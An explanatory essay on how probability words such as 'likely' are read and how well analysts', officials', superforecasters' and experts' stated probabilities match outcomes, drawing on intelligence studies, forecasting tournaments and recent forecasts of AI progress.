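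### How readers turn words into numbers

Kent's colleagues were experts who had debated their wording for weeks, and they still disagreed about what it meant. In the 1960s, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions of likelihood.

Readers fall back on their own sense of probability words even when official definitions are published. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" something more likely.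 When the sentences also included the numerical range, participants' estimates were closer to the official meanings and they distinguished better between the terms. The same pattern appeared across the samples and languages.

An earlier American experiment by Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations were also related to their politics and their beliefs about climate change. This is a particular problem for policy forecasts, because readers who disagree about a law may read different odds into the same sentence about it.

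In a 2021 experiment, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin showed 1,202 participants probabilities expressed in words, numbers or both. Participants who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed better with the official scale than those who saw only words. Adding words to the numbers did not improve agreement further.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem more serious. Kent noticed that "unlikely" sounds dismissive even when an event has a 30% chance of happening, which is high for a serious danger.

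Authors can also disagree about how to use a scale. The IPCC has used *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* since 2010. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, describes criticism that authors apply the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

A verbal scale would lose information even if every reader understood it perfectly, because everything from 55% to 80% becomes "likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics from a forecasting tournament, in which people predict the same events and are scored, then rounded the forecasts to match verbal categories, including those that US analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts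 less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities or short-range questions. Accuracy fell more with coarser scales, and it fell most for the best forecasters.

If the right probability is p and the forecaster gives q, the average Brier score gets worse by (p − q)². Suppose an analyst correctly believes an event has a 78% chance and writes "likely", which the reader takes to mean 67.5%, the middle of the American range. The average penalty is (0.78 − 0.675)², or about 0.011. If the true probabilities are spread evenly across a category and the reader always assumes the middle, the average penalty is the square of the category's width divided by 12. This is about 0.005 for the American "likely", which is 25 percentage points wide, and about 0.009 for each level of a scale that divides all probabilities equally into low, medium and high.

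These losses are small. The overconfident think tank in the earlier scoring example had a calibration error of 0.025, about five times the average penalty for "likely". Misunderstandings can cause much larger losses. If an author correctly estimates 65% but a reader takes the label to mean 35%, the reader's average penalty is 0.09. Numbers are therefore useful mainly because they prevent such misunderstandings, and less because they are more precise.

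### The case for words

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. That concern is reasonable for a forecast of 63.7%, but a British analyst who writes "likely" has already committed to a range of about 55–75%, so printing that range would add no precision. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to give a probability range instead of a verbal term when they have enough information. The tournament results also show that finer distinctions between probabilities carry some real information, at least for questions like those in the contest.

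Words are easier to write than numbers and more pleasant to read. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writers on such uncertain subjects could convey only a general impression. One accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted that many readers wanted only the general idea and would not notice a carefully chosen term. That is a good reason not to rely on a glossary at the back of a report, but not a reason to leave a number such as "(about 70%)" out of the sentence itself.

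Using words instead of percentages does not appear to make authors more cautious, though some may hope it will. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, had some of them answer in the official American terms instead of percentages and found no meaningful difference in their biases.

Vague words protect writers from blame. Kent thought analysts often chose phrases like "serious possibility" to avoid responsibility for a difficult estimate.

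An author who has no basis for any number should say so. Writing "50%" or "about as likely as not" would mislead readers, because both are estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales as early as 1976, according to the National Intelligence University. It used percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in its sources. The agency later dropped the experiment but kept using numbers in some reports.

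### Questions to ask of a label

A reader who comes across "likely" or "high confidence" in a list can ask:

- Does the label describe how probable the event is, or how good the evidence is? The answer may be in a footnote, as it is in the Takshashila Institution's report.
- What percentages did the author attach to it? If there are none, "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 100%, since the official scales alone cover that range.
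- Is the whole range above or below the probability at which I would act? If it is, I don't need a more precise estimate.
- How much does the estimate depend on one source or one assumption, and do other informed people give a very different number?
- What could change the estimate, when will that information arrive, and what would it cost me to wait for it?

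## Whether intelligence analysts' labels match outcomes

A published scale can define "likely" as 55–80%, but the events that analysts call likely may happen more or less often than that. Checking this requires a record of forecasts and their outcomes, which intelligence agencies seldom keep. The CIA's Abbot Smith recalls in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that whenever he gave a talk about the estimates, someone asked for their score. He once tried to calculate it by counting right and wrong judgements, but found this impossible.

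Researchers have since scored several sets of judgements and found conflicting results. Canadian analysts were accurate but too cautious. In a much larger survey, national security officials were so overconfident that most of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

### Canadian intelligence reports

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes reports on foreign affairs for the Canadian government. From 2005 to 2011, analysts in its Middle East and Africa division put numbers beside most of their forecasts in internal versions of these reports, as in "very unlikely [1/10]". Mandel recalls in Policy Options that the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. The numbers also made it possible to score the forecasts.

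Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgements by 15 analysts in the reports. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). That left 2,315 plain forecasts, of which they scored 1,514. The analysts were right 94% of the time if any probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event will happen. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240.

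Experience helped a little. For a pair of events in which only one happened, senior analysts' forecasts would have given that event the higher probability about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

Mandel and Barnes left out some forecasts, mostly because the wording was vague or the outcome was unclear, and these were probably less accurate than the rest. In their checks, the Brier score worsened only a little, to 0.090 when forecasts with unclear outcomes got partial credit and to 0.097 when vague wording was treated as 50%. Partial credit is lenient, since a 90% forecast of an event that partly happened is penalized very little. But even with both changes together, the score would be no worse than about 0.12.

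Mandel and Barnes give no score for a no-change forecast, which is a more serious gap. They counted a forecast such as "President X will not be elected" as an event that happened if X lost, so the base rate doesn't show how often the situation in a country changed, and readers can't tell how many of the successful forecasts predicted no change.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than the outcomes justified. They were more cautious about forecasts that experts later rated as harder, and about those that mattered more to policymakers. They still usually took a clear position, giving very few forecasts a probability between 40% and 60%.

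Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. An analyst has to defend a forecast to a manager, and both may have to defend it to sceptical officials. This would explain why the analysts were more cautious on important subjects. But the study didn't vary how accountable they were, so it can't show that accountability was the cause.

### Correcting the underconfidence

A reader who knows that a source is too cautious can make its forecasts more extreme. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

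t = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so if a is 1, nothing changes. They found that 2.2 worked best. With that value, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or about 92%.

After the correction, the stated probabilities typically differed from the share of events that happened by 4.2 percentage points, down from 12.7. (This difference is the square root of the Brier score's calibration error.) The correction doesn't change discrimination, because forecasts that shared a probability before it still share one afterwards, so the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060.

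The analysts' scale had only nine levels, and 92% wasn't one of them, so Mandel and Barnes tried a simpler version that moves each forecast to another level on the scale. It changes 60% to 75%, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%. The typical gap was almost as small, at 4.6 points. But the unit would then describe events as certain when its analysts had expressed some doubt, and a minister who took this literally would see no reason to prepare for any other outcome.

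Mandel and Barnes chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, which makes it look more effective than it is. The exaggeration is probably small, since they had 1,514 forecasts and only one number to choose. A change of staff or subject could affect how well the correction works by more than that. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also point out that some readers may already adjust for a cautious source, and would then be adjusting forecasts that had already been corrected.

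### Whether the questions were easy

Mandel and Barnes contrasted their results with those of an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that political experts were overconfident. The Canadian forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the comparison was uneven. Many of the earlier forecasts were about events five or more years away, and the experts made them anonymously. Ninety-six percent of the Canadian forecasts were about events less than a year away, and the analysts were accountable for them. Over similar periods, the best teams in a forecasting tournament scored about as well as the Canadian analysts.

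The Canadian questions may also have been easier. More than half of the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it varies little, rather than in St Louis. Experts rated 55% of the Canadian forecasts as "harder", but they did so after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things once looked. They also compared the forecasts only with one another.

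The outcome may not show how hard a question was to forecast. Tetlock and Mellers imagine forecasting whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a grader may call the question easy, even though one nervous junior officer could have changed the outcome.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested the objection that easy questions explained the analysts' good results. They used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, and could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. As before, the analysts did well but were underconfident. Their nearly certain forecasts, with probabilities of 5% or less or 95% or more, separated events from non-events less well than the others and were no better calibrated, although they should have been the best if easy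 questions explained the results. The reports' key judgements, their most authoritative conclusions, were as accurate as the rest.

These results count against the idea that a large number of obvious forecasts produced the good score. They don't show that the questions were as hard as Tetlock's, because they compare Canadian forecasts only with each other. The Canadian analysts and Tetlock's forecasters would have to answer the same questions to settle that.

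According to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the other 1,609 forecasts in the larger set, or 44% of the total, were too imprecise to score. When the researchers treated each of these as a 50% probability, the set as a whole was still more accurate than several guessing strategies, but forecasts this vague are of little use to a minister.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and analysed the same data further. The forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers. But much of the accuracy disappeared if readers relied on their own understanding of the probability words. The secretariat left the numbers out of its finished reports, so the policymakers who received them may have taken away much less accurate forecasts than the ones Mandel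 and Barnes scored.

### American reports as their readers understood them

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from 41 American intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014. Each report gave the agreed views of analysts from several agencies. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Most questions had only two or three readers.

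Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with the prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff use points to bet on events. The market's probabilities were closer to the outcomes, with an average gap of 0.302 against 0.416 for the reports. Neither source was well calibrated:

| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: happened | Market: questions | Market: happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
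| About 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| About 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| About 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| About 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| About 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event a 0% chance would have earned a Brier score of roughly 0.18. Readers' estimates of the probabilities the reports implied scored 0.252, no better than giving every event a 50% chance.

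Part of the problem may be that readers took warnings as forecasts. Stastny and Lehner give an invented example, similar to the real passages, in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one group "might" confront another and that this "could" lead to widespread fighting. Such a passage may be reasonable as a warning, but a reader who has to turn it into a probability can easily choose one that is too high. Readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers.

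The questions were also often narrower than the reports, but this doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. "Widespread internal violence" might become a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week, which is less probable. But for 28 of the questions, Stastny and Lehner kept the reports' loose wording, and the average gap was about the same.

Mandel disputed the comparison with the market. The readers had given their own forecasts just before they estimated what each report implied, and he doubted they could put their own views aside. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match), and readers whose own forecasts were accurate also appeared to find accurate forecasts in the reports. In his view, the study had compared the market with five individual analysts. When he scored the readers' own forecasts, they were about as accurate as the market's.

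The two researchers replied that some correlation is inevitable when both answers concern the same events. If a person guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the official forecast, the two lists will match closely because both will be higher in summer. The researchers therefore compared one reader's own views with what other readers found in the reports. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both answers came from the same person. They concluded that the readers' own opinions accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their estimates.

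Their reply weakens Mandel's claim that the estimates mostly reflected the readers' opinions. But it doesn't show that the reports' writers were bad forecasters, because nobody knows what probabilities they had in mind. The study is better evidence about communication, because even experienced analysts who had the whole report inferred probabilities that were little use for predicting what would happen.

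In 37 cases, a reader's own forecast moved in the opposite direction from the report's apparent conclusion, and 32 of these changes were improvements. These readers seem to have learned something from the report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

### American estimates of nuclear proliferation

Nicholas Miller examined how well US intelligence judged which countries wanted nuclear weapons or would try to get them. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* covers 199 testable judgements from national estimates written between 1957 and 1966, most of which extended up to ten years ahead. He left out another 54 because they were too vague.

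About 78% of the testable judgements were right, but this average hides a sudden change. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts were right 49% of the time, and from 1960 to 1966 they were right 87% of the time. Their labels became much more reliable too:

| Probability in the estimate | Proved true, 1957–58 | Proved true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
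| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

The early analysts predicted too much change. About three-quarters of their judgements were that a country wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, compared with a third in the later period. The share of these positive judgements that were right rose from 44% to 84%, so the improvement did not come only from saying "no" more often.

Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures, and the appendix tests several other explanations. The improvement remained when he compared each country only with itself, so the analysts hadn't simply moved on to easier countries. They hadn't become vaguer either. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, before President Kennedy took office in 1961 and gave the subject more attention. The new satellite system that the United States introduced in mid-1959 mostly covered countries other than those where the estimates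 improved.

The evidence for learning is still weaker than a sample of 199 judgements would suggest. All the early judgements come from two estimates, which may have relied on the same mistaken assumption about how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. A fifth of the judgements concern West Germany or Japan, so the analysts could be right or wrong about the same country many times. The result shows that one organisation's labels can go from badly overconfident to fairly accurate within about three years. An old track record may therefore be a poor guide to the organisation's current work.

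### A survey of 1,894 officials

The largest collection of judgements comes from Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They were studying at military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States, and nearly three-quarters were serving officers. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements.

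Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

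The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them, so the wording of a single question added about five percentage points to the average answer. An author can guard against this by estimating both the chance that a law will pass and the chance that it will fail, and checking that they add up to 100%.

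Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 2,500 judgements were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though Friedman warns that these may have been harder.

He also tested a brief form of training. Before the survey, a random group of officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less certain answers. This group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always said 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less certain answers, and little came from being better at telling true statements from false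 ones.

### Why the results conflict

Canadian analysts often consulted colleagues and other experts on a forecast, and a manager reviewed it. The officials in Friedman's survey answered alone and fairly quickly. Review may well improve forecasts, but it can't fully explain the difference. A senior board headed by Sherman Kent supervised the American proliferation estimates, and those of 1957–58 were still wrong half the time.

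Analysts can also leave out questions they can't answer, or answer them in words too vague to score. Suppose an analyst considers 100 questions, has good evidence on 60 and can only guess at the other 40. If the analyst is right 95% of the time with evidence and 50% without it, answering everything gives a success rate of 77%, while answering only the 60 gives 95%. The officials in the survey couldn't be selective in this way, because somebody else had written the statements and they had to answer all of them.

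This could explain much of the difference in accuracy, but not why the Canadian analysts understated how much they knew. Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which fits the two studies if the Canadian questions were easier. Within the Canadian data, however, the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. The difficulty ratings are open to Tetlock and Mellers's objection about hindsight, though.

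An experiment shows that the same people can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, asked 70 Canadian analysts two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. In the first, the analysts judged whether statements such as "New York has more people than Tokyo" were true, and said how sure they were. Before any training, they were right about 80% of the time and were underconfident. In the second, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident on this task, giving ranges that were much too narrow.

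The experiment also casts doubt on accountability as a full explanation. Analysts have good reason to hedge a forecast that could embarrass a minister, but they risk little by answering a question about Tokyo incorrectly. Kelly and Mandel therefore expected their analysts to be overconfident, but they were not on the true-or-false task.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks were very different. The Canadian analysts made short-term forecasts about regions they knew well and could avoid committing themselves on the hardest points. The officials answered questions that other people had written, on a wide range of military, economic and political subjects. Review and accountability may have added to the difference. A proper test would give both groups the same questions and, within each group, have some people answer alone and others go through a full review.

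### Opposite corrections

The two sets of results support opposite advice about how to interpret the same stated probability. The table shows several stated probabilities, the values the Canadian formula gives for them, and how often statements with those probabilities were true in Friedman's survey.

| Stated probability | Corrected by the Canadian formula | True in Friedman's survey |
|---|---|---|
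| 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 80% | 95% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 57% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 62% |

Suppose a company should prepare for a new law if the chance of it passing is above 70%, and an adviser puts that chance at 90%. If the adviser is as underconfident as the Canadian analysts, the true chance is about 99% and the company should prepare. But if the adviser is as overconfident as the officials in the survey, the true chance is about 57%, which is too low to justify spending money on preparation.

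A company that knows nothing about the adviser's record could give each possibility equal weight and use the average of 99% and 57%, which is 78%. This is a guess about the adviser, and even 10 or 20 scored forecasts from the same person could shift it considerably. Applying the wrong correction in full would be much worse than leaving the 90% alone. If the true chance were 57%, the average penalty on the Brier scale would be about 0.18 for using 99%, compared with 0.11 for using 90%.

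Training can also make analysts' confidence less accurate. After their first test, Kelly and Mandel's analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial course that covers techniques such as imagining that an answer is wrong and explaining why. The course made them less confident on both tasks, which made their ranges more realistic but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. Giving such a course to analysts like those in the Canadian secretariat, without first checking their record, might make their forecasts less useful.

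### Confidence ratings have not been tested

All of these studies scored probabilities, or words that stand for them. No published study appears to have tested whether ratings of high, moderate and low confidence, which describe how well founded a judgement is, match what happens later. The invented passage in Stastny and Lehner's paper contains the phrase "moderate confidence", but they treated it as part of the forecast and asked readers to infer a single probability from the whole report. In Kelly and Mandel's experiment, "confidence" meant the chance of being right.

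The difference between high and low confidence should appear in how far analysts' estimates move as new evidence arrives. Counting how often "high confidence" judgements come true would not be a fair test, because events with a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time under either rating.

An agency could test its analysts' confidence ratings by recording a probability and a separate confidence rating for each forecast, then asking the analysts to update the probability every month. It could compare the average size of the changes under each rating and check whether the "low confidence" probabilities were less well calibrated. If the probabilities changed as much under "high" as under "low", the rating would not help a reader decide whether to act now or wait for more information.

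## What forecasting tournaments show about technology

The Canadian analysts and the officials in Friedman's survey are hard to compare because they answered different questions. A forecasting tournament avoids this problem by scoring everyone's probabilities on the same questions. The US intelligence prediction market works in much the same way, and its forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the estimates readers made from written reports.

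Tournaments also avoid several faults of horizon scans. Organisers must set a deadline and resolution criteria before anyone answers, so a forecaster can't claim later that a vague sentence came true. Forecasters give numbers, so nobody has to guess what "likely" meant. An easy set of questions improves everyone's score, so forecasters can still be compared with each other.

Tournament organisers choose the questions, and they tend to choose ones that will have clear answers soon. If nobody writes a question about a new technology, no forecaster loses points when it arrives. A good tournament record therefore shows that someone can judge how probable a listed development is, but not that they would have thought to list it.

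### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

Modern tournaments grew out of Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. The average expert did about as well as random guessing, and statistical models that extended past trends did better than the best group of experts.

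In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community invited university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. In the first year, people who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. The project called its best 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. The name is now used for anyone selected for a strong record in earlier tournaments.

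Combining forecasts also helped, for reasons a simple example shows. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, 60% and 30% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the three scores average 0.42 and the average forecast scores 0.36. Either way, the average forecast scores 0.06 better than the three people do on average, and that difference equals the variance of their forecasts. One of the three will still score better than the average forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one.

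The project also moved its combined forecasts away from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, those reasons together may justify 85%, but not if they all come from the same article.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions concerned politics and resolved within a year. The best longer-term test of technology forecasting is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

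By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first scores. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
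|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises are stronger evidence against the forecasters' views than one, which would prove little. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the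 experts. The superforecasters' view of AI was probably wrong, more so than the experts'.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

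The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technologies such as hydrogen and carbon capture, so the results from either field alone could mislead a reader about which group forecasts technology better.

### Who was most accurate

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts (on questions in their own fields) were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

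The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules. A no-change forecast repeats the latest value, while trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. If a city received 100 complaints about drone noise two years ago and 120 last year, the first rule predicts 120 this year and the second 140. Individual participants, including the superforecasters, did not beat either rule.

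The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast does very well on such questions, but it is useless for a horizon scan because it never predicts anything new. It would also have failed on the AI questions, where the change was large. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score and still fail on the few questions that matter most to a planner.

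The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, enough to move an average forecaster ahead of about 84% of participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term danger to trust, but it didn't. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Skill at short-term forecasting may still be relevant to long-term questions. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which weakens any correlation, and with 169 people a correlation below about 0.15 would not be distinguishable from chance.

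The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts' Brier score on the question will be better by 0.15, and if he hasn't, the superforecasters' will be better by only 0.008. Many such questions will have to resolve before the scores can show which group's low probabilities were more accurate.

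Buyers of forecasts have good reason to prefer the median forecast of a well-informed group to that of any individual, however distinguished. Before paying for either, they should extend the recent trend, which costs almost nothing and was at least as accurate here. Forecasters can then explain why the trend might break. A person's record in one field is weak evidence of their accuracy in another, so a superforecaster who earned the title by predicting elections and wars still needs a record on AI.

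### Metaculus's early record on AI

In an older analysis, Metaculus examined how well its users had forecast AI questions, including some about funding, company strategy and laws. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with good forecasting records and moves the result away from 50%.

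| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Simple baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The score for numerical questions works like the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold, and lower is again better. The baseline forecast assigns a 50% probability on yes-or-no questions and spreads probability evenly over all permitted answers on numerical ones.

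Metaculus published the analysis to rebut a claim that the crowd's forecasts on AI were "near chance". Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That fairly answers the charge that the crowd was badly calibrated, but good calibration doesn't show that the forecasts were very informative.

The 50% baseline also makes the result look better than it is. If the AI questions resolved "yes" about 30% of the time, as the site's yes-or-no questions usually do, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.210, almost the same as the Community Prediction's score. The Metaculus Prediction would still have scored clearly better.

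Moving the crowd's forecasts away from 50% seems to have helped on the yes-or-no questions, though giving extra weight to people with good records may account for part of the gain. On numerical questions about the same subject, the same crowd's forecast did slightly worse after adjustment. The crowd was already overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and making a forecast more extreme makes overconfidence worse.

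### Newer forecasts of AI progress

More recent checks mostly confirm that people expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

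Todd has a stake in the conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he also acknowledges that his article underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Trend extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but its accuracy depends on which measure the forecaster extends and how far back the trend starts. If progress is accelerating, a straight-line extrapolation will be too low.

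Some forecasters did expect too much. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data arrived. The result depends on how they combined the predictions. Their averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. By all of these measures, the scenario predicted progress that was too fast, but someone who used it to plan for 2025 would have been much better prepared for the advance in AI than someone who assumed no change.

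Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says it wants to find the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other subjects. It does not appear to have published scores for the panel yet, but it should be able to score some questions fairly soon. For example, the eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about near-term growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

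Until the forecasts are scored, the spread of opinion on the panel is more informative than the median. The median forecasts for AI research were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected much faster progress, with AI solving at least 60% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by 2030.

One LEAP forecast can already be partly checked. In February 2026 the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

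### Machine forecasters in 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that makes it search for news, look up base rates, produce several forecasts and combine them. ForecastBench tests such systems in rounds, taking half of each round's questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

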